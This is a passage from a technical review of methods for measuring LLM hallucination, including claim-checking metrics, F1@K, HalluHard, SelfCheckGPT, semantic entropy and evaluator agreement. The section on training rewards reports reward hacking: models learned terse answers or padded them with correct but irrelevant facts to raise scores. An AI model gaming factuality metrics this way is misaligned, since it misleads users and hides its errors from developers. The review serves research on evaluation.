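Both versions rank the systems correctly, but each is off from the human score by more than six points on at least one system. A developer with a new model has no human score to show which version to trust. Min and colleagues suggest running both.

The version that gives the more accurate overall score can be worse at judging individual claims. The ChatGPT version was better than the LLaMA version at finding unsupported claims in all three systems' biographies, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which pushed the score upward. The LLaMA version made more mistakes, but they largely canceled out in the scores for InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies. An accurate overall score is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, which matters to anyone who wants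 to use them to correct false claims.

### SAFE and VeriScore

Biographies suit this method because they consist mostly of names, dates and events, and Wikipedia covers many people well. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other topics by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE has a model write a search query for a claim, read the short excerpts that come back, and use them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

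Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that both systems extract too much. SAFE's claims included "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search can confirm, and "3.2 is a number", which is not worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. It uses the surrounding sentences as context, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts. Each claim then becomes a search query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results.

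Three annotators compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The setup somewhat favored VeriScore, however. The annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, and Song and colleagues left out SAFE's final relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked, although Song and colleagues found that it also removes claims worth checking.

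Their study of the verdict stage matters more for interpreting the scores. Annotators compared 320 claims with the search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. All three annotators labeled 50 claims and agreed on 82% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73.

VeriScore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported". In this sample, the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims and was mixed for another 7. The other 128 could be false, or true but hard to confirm. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore does not mean that 45% of the claims are false.

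Newer versions keep the same basic design. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source implementation of FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Song and colleagues used GPT-4 and smaller models trained on the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so two published VeriScores may come from quite different evaluators.

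### Adding recall with F1@K

Claim precision does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring recall properly would require a list of everything a good answer should contain, and such a list rarely exists for open questions.

SAFE and VeriScore use a target number of claims, K, instead. If an answer contains C claims and the evidence supports S of them:

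precision P = S / C

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 64, an answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/64, so its F1@K is about 0.09. An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.625, and an F1@K of about 0.70. If K were 3, the short answer would score 1 and the long one 0.89. The long answer scores higher whenever K is 4 or more.

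K therefore determines how much a model should write. For each type of question, VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. The values ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for questions written to require long factual answers. Adding a few verbose models to the comparison can raise K and lower the scores of the other models, even though their answers have not changed.

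Researchers also define K in different ways. *Only Say What You Know* defines it as the median number of supported claims. If the typical answer had 50 claims, 40 of them supported, K would be 50 under the first definition and the answer would score 0.80. Under the second, K would be 40 and the same answer would score 0.89.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 across their six sets of questions, and a later version averaged 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the later version's shorter answers (about 9 sentences instead of 16). The metric therefore penalizes a good one-sentence answer even when the question needs no more.

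The formula also rewards some guessing. As long as S is no greater than K, it simplifies to:

F1@K = 2 × S / (C + K)

Adding a claim raises the expected score if the evaluator's chance of finding support for it is more than half the current score, or S / (C + K). The answer with 40 of 50 claims supported scores 0.70, so any claim with more than a 35% chance of support is worth adding. Adding ten claims, only four of them supported, would raise the score to 0.71 but lower precision from 80% to 73%. A developer who cares mainly about hallucination should look at precision and the number of claims separately, not just at F1@K.

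### Where errors enter

Mistakes at an early step carry through to the final score. A common one is splitting a sentence too finely. SAFE extracted four claims from one passage: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house is a museum but not a notable one, two true claims offset two false ones that repeat the same exaggeration. Because every claim has equal weight, how a model divides the text can change the text's score.

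Splitting a claim can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. Keeping the claim whole preserves its meaning, but search results are then less likely to confirm it.

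Other claims lose their context. FActScore produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the actor. The missing name does little harm when the evaluator searches only that actor's Wikipedia page, but a web search for the same words could return pages about anyone who appeared in the film.

The filter for unverifiable claims can hide errors. If it wrongly discarded the claim about the clinic's 12% rise, only the three supported claims would remain, and precision would go from 75% to 100%. An error is more likely to be discarded if it is worded vaguely. A filter may keep "patient numbers rose by 12%" but drop "the clinic is going from strength to strength", although both could mislead a reader about a clinic that is losing patients.

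Missing evidence usually makes the measured hallucination rate too high. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from the ChatGPT version of their evaluator. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages did not directly support or contradict the claim. For example, five passages cannot show that an actor never appeared in a particular film, because that requires reading the whole page. In another 17%, irrelevant passages caused the error.

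Sometimes a true claim appears nowhere in the reference source. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and found that three were correct. One concerned a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books but not on Wikipedia. The reference source can also be wrong. One Wikipedia page said that a film had won its director several awards for a debut, but a table on the same page listed only one.

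Even when it is given the right passage, the model judging a claim may rely on its own assumptions. The LLaMA evaluator accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia described him as a Canadian architect. The word-probability test, which estimates how well Wikipedia's text predicts each word of a claim, caught this mistake.

### Raising the score with safe or trivial claims

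A model can improve its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of questions a model declines to answer and the number of facts per answer alongside its score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37.

A model can also raise its precision by padding an answer with obvious truths. The clinic response has three supported claims out of four, so its precision is 75%. Adding six statements such as "The Marlow clinic is a clinic" and "Clinics treat patients" would raise that to 90% without removing the false claim. F1@K does not prevent this, because each supported trivial statement also counts toward K.

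*Core* (2024) found that popular precision metrics often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It adds a module that selects informative claims before the evaluator calculates the score. The module works with different metrics and made them harder to inflate with repetitive or uninformative text. In the clinic example, an ideal selection would discard the six additions and return precision to 75%.

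The filter does not address omissions, so an answer with only one claim still gets perfect precision if that claim is informative and correct. The filter also needs a standard for what counts as informative, which can depend on the reader. "Aspirin is a drug" is trivial to a doctor but may be useful to someone learning English. Such a filter is most worth using when developers train a model to score well on the metric, because training can teach the model to exploit weaknesses that would rarely matter otherwise.

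### Factuality scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Factuality scores can be used for this training, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models rewarded for precision alone learned to write shorter, less detailed answers.

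Rewarding the number of facts as well let models score well with correct but irrelevant facts. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it hardly addressed the question. In principle, a model could score well by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in response to every prompt.

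Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, but each extra fact adds less than the one before. To discourage irrelevant answers, B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

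In the F1@K example, even the first term is now slightly higher for the longer answer, and the second term widens the gap. On the first term, the shorter answer, with three of three claims supported, scores 3/4, or 0.75, while the longer answer, with 40 of 50 supported, scores 40/51, or 0.78.

Speed was another obstacle, because training requires scoring a huge number of answers. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues reduced this to less than five seconds by processing claims and searches in parallel. Averaged over six sets of questions, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than half the time.

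Chen and colleagues used their fast version of VeriScore for training and the original for the final test. They offer this as partial evidence that the model had not merely learned to score well with one evaluator. But the two versions use the same method, so if both tend to accept a certain kind of false claim, training could encourage such claims and the test would fail to detect them. Human labels on answers from before and after training would be stronger evidence.

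Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and adds a reward for a correct final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces web searches during training with a prepared checklist of facts and a separate model that estimates truthfulness. This takes fewer resources. The reward also differs from the metric used in the final evaluation, which makes that evaluation a somewhat more independent check.

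### Checking the citations: HalluHard

Easy questions are no longer much of a test for the best models. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, a set of questions from the SAFE project. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

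The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. The evaluator can then check separately whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim fails the second check because, under the paper's criteria, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

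Search excerpts are often too short for that check. HalluHard's evaluator runs up to five rounds of searches, stopping early if it has enough evidence. It opens web pages and PDFs, selects about 1,500 words of relevant text and uses them to judge both questions. If it still cannot decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web by itself. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

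To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, they judged whole responses, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined elsewhere in the answer. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained even one nonexistent package or function.

These are the hallucination rates for the strongest models they tested with and without web search:

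| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The 30.2% average has no single denominator because it combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response. It also does not show that, with search, Claude's rate rose slightly in programming and GPT-5.2's rose slightly in law. The models date from late 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

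On the citation-based subjects, hallucination rates generally rose over the three turns and models sometimes repeated their own mistakes, which a single-turn benchmark would miss. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later.

The two checks show more clearly what search changed. For research questions, it cut Claude's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap, because the evaluator's instructions treat the content as unsupported whenever the reference fails. Subtracting reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it:

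| Model, research questions | Reference fails | Content fails | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search halved this last kind of error for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the sources. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier for the models to read.

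The hallucination rate on HalluHard can be higher or lower than the percentage of claims that are false. A true claim counts as hallucinated if the model cites the wrong source for it, and a partly supported claim gets no partial credit. In one case, the evaluator rejected a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The evaluator extracts only claims that come with a citation, so it misses false statements without one. It is also instructed not to count a claim as hallucinated if a technical problem blocks access to the source.

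Fan and colleagues tested the evaluator on ten research answers. Two postgraduate students labeled about 120 claims, which took around ten hours, and then agreed on a consensus label for each. The same claims went through SAFE and a commercial alternative, an OpenAI model with web search:

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
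| HalluHard's evaluator with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's evaluator did best on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model, but it beat that model by only about four claims. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement, which could be high because every model failed on at least 75% of its research claims without search.

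When the evaluator beat SAFE on content, about half the time it was because it had more text to read. In one case, a physics review supported a claim about rare particle decays, but the search excerpts described the review only in general terms, so SAFE rejected the claim. Most of the other differences were about how closely a claim had to follow the source's wording, which was also the main reason the two students disagreed.

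In a second test, one person reviewed 100 of the evaluator's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. Reviewing a verdict is easier than labeling from scratch, but it can make the reviewer more likely to agree.

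## Can hallucination be detected without anything to check against?

When an evaluator has no source text, and searching the web for every claim would be too slow or would find nothing, several methods rely only on the model that wrote the answer. They measure the model's uncertainty and treat it as a sign of error. They assume that a model will give a high probability to a fact it has learned well and repeat it when asked again, while a made-up answer will have a low probability and change from one attempt to the next.

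### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compare two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it will spread the probability over many occupations, and whichever one it writes is likely to be wrong.

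Perplexity summarizes the probabilities p of the N tokens in an answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Perplexity is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. Suppose a model writes "It is in Buckinghamshire" from memory, with one token per word and probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The perplexity is about 1.6. If the sentence went on for another 16 tokens at 0.9 each, perplexity would fall to 1.2, although the probability of "Buckinghamshire" would still be 0.2. Some detectors therefore use the probability of the least likely token instead of an average over all tokens.

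Perplexity takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But a low probability may only mean that the answer could be worded in several good ways. A model could divide its probability among "Buckinghamshire", "Bucks" and "the south-east", all of which might be correct.

Many providers also keep these probabilities private. Manakul and colleagues tried to get around this by using a different model, LLaMA-30B, to assign probabilities to text that GPT-3 had written. LLaMA's average token probability was only slightly better than chance at finding false sentences.

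### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT, proposed by Manakul and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. The model answers the same prompt another 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The evaluator then compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the 20 new answers.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples, including BERTScore, generated questions and an entailment checker. In the most accurate version, they asked an LLM whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across samples. If 4 of 20 samples put the clinic in Buckinghamshire and the other 16 name different counties, "It is in Buckinghamshire" scores 0.8.

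The method was tested on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly false. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of items that are hallucinated, so the baseline for detecting all false sentences is 73%. The last column shows results for the harder task of finding completely false sentences in passages that were not fabricated throughout.

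| Method | All false sentences | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 73.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2% | 38.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment checker | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT with an LLM | 93.4% | 53.2% |
| LLM with a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6% | 65.3% |

On the easier task, the samples were as useful as the first paragraph of the real article. On the harder task, the paragraph improved the score by 12 points more than the samples did. Current models make far fewer errors than GPT-3 did, so the harder task better reflects how people would use the method now.

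Generating 20 extra answers takes a lot of compute, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. When SelfCheckGPT used four samples instead of 20, the correlation between its whole-passage scores and human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

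Counting different wordings would exaggerate the uncertainty, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. An LLM or entailment checker groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings.

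semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer has the meaning c. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator estimates P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers with that meaning, then rescaling the totals for all meanings to sum to 1. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the fraction of sampled answers with that meaning, which worked about as well.

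Suppose we ask which county the Marlow clinic is in, and the model answers Buckinghamshire seven times, Berkshire twice and Oxfordshire once. The terms for the three groups are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, if all ten differed. A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms.

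Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, even if they are all wrong. If the model learned the wrong county from its training data and repeats it every time, semantic entropy cannot detect the error. SelfCheckGPT can't either, because every sample supports the false sentence. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such consistent errors from their claims and argue that they need separate methods.

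Semantic entropy also gives one score to the question rather than a separate score to each answer. In the clinic example, "Buckinghamshire" and "Oxfordshire" both get 0.80, although seven samples give the first and only one gives the second. SelfCheckGPT, using the same ten samples, would score them 0.3 and 0.9.

Grouping the answers can introduce errors too. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The checker put these in separate groups, and the evaluator flagged a correct answer as a hallucination.

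Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions and used GPT-4 to compare each answer with a known correct one. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, reached 0.691, and showing the model its own answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698. The labels included every kind of wrong answer, so 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations, but it is the relevant figure for someone who wants to catch all false answers.

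*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with a Bayesian method that matched the performance of other estimators using 41% fewer samples on average.

### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces activations, which are lists of numbers that the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is correct. Once trained, it needs no extra samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with published weights.

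A probe can also learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe for each model on that model's final activations. The probes' average AUROC was 0.687 on questions like the training questions, and they did worse on other sets.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so training requires repeated samples but no reference answers. These probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness, though they did not match sampling methods that use ten times as much compute. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because their entropy is 0.

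*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that all the methods it analyzed performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. After controlling for a misleading pattern in the test data, it found the most advanced detectors no better than simple linear probes.

### Longer answers

Repeated samples are harder to compare when the answer is a biography. One sample may begin with the person's family and the next with their career, so they differ even if the model would give the same facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims and wrote six questions about each one. The model answered each question three times. For each question, the evaluator calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the six results to score the claim.

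Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. Of these claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy did better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, either directly or alongside its own alternative answers. But the method requires 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography in the test. The researchers identify badly targeted questions as the main source of error.

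Other methods don't require writing questions. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies SelfCheckGPT's idea to single facts instead of sentences. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) generates 25 complete answers, uses an entailment checker to decide whether each one supports, contradicts or does not address a claim, and then calculates the entropy of the verdicts.

Under that formula, the entropy is 0 if all 25 samples contradict the claim, the same as if all 25 support it. A claim that appears once and that all the other samples contradict would therefore look safe, although SelfCheckGPT would give it the worst possible score. An evaluator that uses verdict entropy should also check which verdict is most common.

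In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector called the Latent Critic had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter of the outputs, grouped by length, but 0.865 on the longest tenth. An LLM judge's AUROC fell to 0.803 on the same tenth. That group had only 31 outputs, so the difference between the two detectors could be due to chance. It included outputs as short as 292 characters, which is only a few sentences.

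*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 uncertainty scores on three small models. Most scores were useful for short factual questions, but many were close to chance on RAGTruth, whose answers average 194 tokens. The scores' ranking on one dataset also barely predicted their ranking on another. For the same model, the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones).

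The poor result on RAGTruth may be partly due to the type of hallucination it labels, since annotators marked anything that the supplied text did not support. A model that has learned where the Marlow clinic is could add "Buckinghamshire" to a summary with low uncertainty, and the addition would still be unfaithful because the supplied text did not mention it.

### Testing detectors against bad labels

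Researchers need to know which answers are wrong before they can calculate a detector's AUROC. Many papers have judged this by word overlap with a known answer instead of human labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of counting any answer with a ROUGE-L F1 below 0.3 as a hallucination.

The problem is easiest to see when the known answer is a single word. If a correct response has n words and contains that word once, its precision is 1/n and its recall is 1, so:

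F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

The ROUGE score drops below 0.3 once the response has six words. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the known answer is "1813". The response "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words and scores 0.15, so ROUGE labels it a hallucination. Another response, "23 episodes", scores 0.5 against the correct answer, "24 episodes", and passes.

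Janiak and colleagues compared the labels with human judgment on 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions from NQ-Open, a set based on real Google searches. Three annotators labeled each answer, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.799. The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the known answer. Refusals counted as hallucinations throughout.

| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
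|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The agreement figures appear to be Cohen's kappa. All six numbers fit a sample in which people marked 70 answers as hallucinated, ROUGE flagged 167 and the judge flagged 91. On those counts, ROUGE and the judge each missed three hallucinations, but ROUGE wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers and the judge 24. (The paper's discussion of this table describes ROUGE as precise but likely to miss hallucinations, which is the reverse of what the numbers show.)

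Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a random sample. Their other results give a better idea of its usual size. Across all of Mistral's answers to three sets of questions, ROUGE had a precision of 0.63 when measured against the judge's labels, and 0.74 when the prompt included five examples of short answers. Although the judge was often wrong in the human study, these figures suggest that 0.401 is far from typical.

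They then tested existing detectors with both kinds of labels. These are average AUROCs over the three sets of questions, without examples in the prompt. The detector Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary across ten samples.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
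| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Eigenscore looked better than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels, but worse on both with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy was the most stable of the detectors that did well with ROUGE labels.

The paper's best-known result is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584, on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score; the drop is about 31% of the original score. Since 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. This was the worst case, however, and on Llama the average for perplexity rose slightly.

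The study is strong evidence that overlap labels can change which detector appears to be best. It is much weaker evidence about how well detectors work on current models, because it tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers. It does not undermine the main results for SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, because Manakul and colleagues used human labels and Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments for their sentence-length answers.

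The practice continued in late 2025, when *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* proposed a new detector and labeled answers with ROUGE-L at a stricter threshold of 0.5. When the known answer is one word, that threshold rejects any correct response of four words or more.

### Length as a confound

Under ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector that Janiak and colleagues tested, averaged over the three sets of questions in the table above. This is because the F1 formula gives long answers low scores, so ROUGE labels them as hallucinations whether or not they are correct. Any detector that gives long answers a high score will seem to work. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

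Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labeling errors pull every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any of them. But if the errors depend on something that also affects a detector's score, such as answer length, they can make that detector look better or worse than it is. Probability-based detectors are at particular risk because the probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. It is the product of the token probabilities, so at 0.9 per token it is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for 20.

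The two studies disagree about whether length remains useful once the labels improve. Janiak and colleagues found that it does. When the judge supplied the labels and the prompt included examples, the average length of Mistral's ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. They write that length can match or exceed semantic entropy. This is true on some datasets, but on average semantic entropy beat all their length measures for both models. Santilli and colleagues, who tested four models on four datasets, found that length ranked last when an LLM supplied the labels.

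Refusals may account for some of the disagreement. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of those from SQuAD, another of their datasets. Repeating the analysis without refusals would show how much of length's apparent value comes from them.

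Among answers of several sentences, longer ones contain hallucinations more often. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports that, in one Llama model's RAGTruth answers, annotators found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on these answers, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but among answers of similar length its AUROC was close to chance. A detector based on length can therefore identify the answers most likely to contain an error, but not which sentence is wrong.

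Researchers can control for this by comparing hallucinated and clean answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four small models, which reduced the AUROC of length to 0.50–0.53. It then used RAGTruth as an outside test, scoring existing answers with probabilities from Phi-3-mini. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.606, and the best combination of signals reached 0.648.

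RAGTruth answers come with a source text, so an evaluator could check them directly instead of relying on uncertainty. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested popular detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, including a new collection with very long sources. A basic LLM judge was competitive with the popular detectors, though all the detectors had ample room to improve.

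## How well do evaluators agree with human annotators?

Published agreement between evaluators and human annotators ranges from about chance to nearly as high as the agreement between two experts. Much of that variation comes from how researchers choose the test items, what they show the evaluator and which statistic they report. The human labels also contain errors, which limits how high any evaluator can score.

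### Six evaluators on the same data

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the output of six evaluators with existing labels on five sets of responses. Three sets are from Begin, a collection of chatbot replies that annotators labeled as faithful, unfaithful or generic, and exclude the generic replies. The other two sets are from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote hallucinated answers and replies on request.

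Q² and a version of BERTScore compared each response with the supplied text. UniEval's consistency score comes from a model trained to rate several qualities of a text, and Critic is an entailment checker trained on conversations. The fifth evaluator was an LLM judge, which was listed as GPT-4 but was actually the smaller GPT-4o mini. The sixth combined the other five.

The paper's main table mixes two measures. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve for evaluators that return a score, and weighted F1 for those that return a verdict. Weighted F1 calculates F1 once for the hallucinated class and once for the clean class, then averages the two in proportion to the number of items in each. An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six, which makes them easier to compare:

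| Evaluator | Main table, average | Measure in the main table | Weighted F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.74 | Weighted F1 | 0.74 |
| Combination of the other five | 0.72 | Area under the curve | 0.73 |
| Q² | 0.68 | Area under the curve | 0.57 |
| Critic | 0.67 | Weighted F1 | 0.67 |
| BERTScore against the supplied text | 0.65 | Area under the curve | 0.66 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | Area under the curve | 0.54 |

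Q² is third in the main table but fifth on weighted F1. The judge comes first either way.

Weighted F1 can also mislead when one class dominates, because an evaluator can score well by always choosing that class. In one of the Begin sets, about 83% of the 2,950 replies are hallucinated. A program that flags every reply has an F1 of 0.91 on the hallucinated class and 0 on the clean class, so its weighted F1 is 0.75. UniEval flagged all but one reply and also scored 0.75. Critic, which marked 107 replies as clean, scored only slightly higher, at 0.77.

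On another Begin set, the GPT-4 judge was far more useful than flagging everything, even though it scored 0.71 and flagging everything would score 0.74. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 62% of the hallucinated replies and only 9% of the clean ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 76%, compared with 50% for flagging everything.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that evaluators which flag everything have a limited understanding of hallucination, but the way they chose thresholds probably contributed to the flagging. For each evaluator that returns a score, they used the threshold with the highest weighted F1, which will flag nearly everything if most items are hallucinated and the scores separate the classes poorly. Even the combination of all five evaluators flagged every reply but one on two of the Begin sets.

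The evaluators' scores correlated only weakly with each other, and on Begin, UniEval's scores had a moderate negative correlation with the judge's. UniEval and BERTScore were right about more than 80% of the same replies in two Begin sets, but only because both flagged almost all of them.

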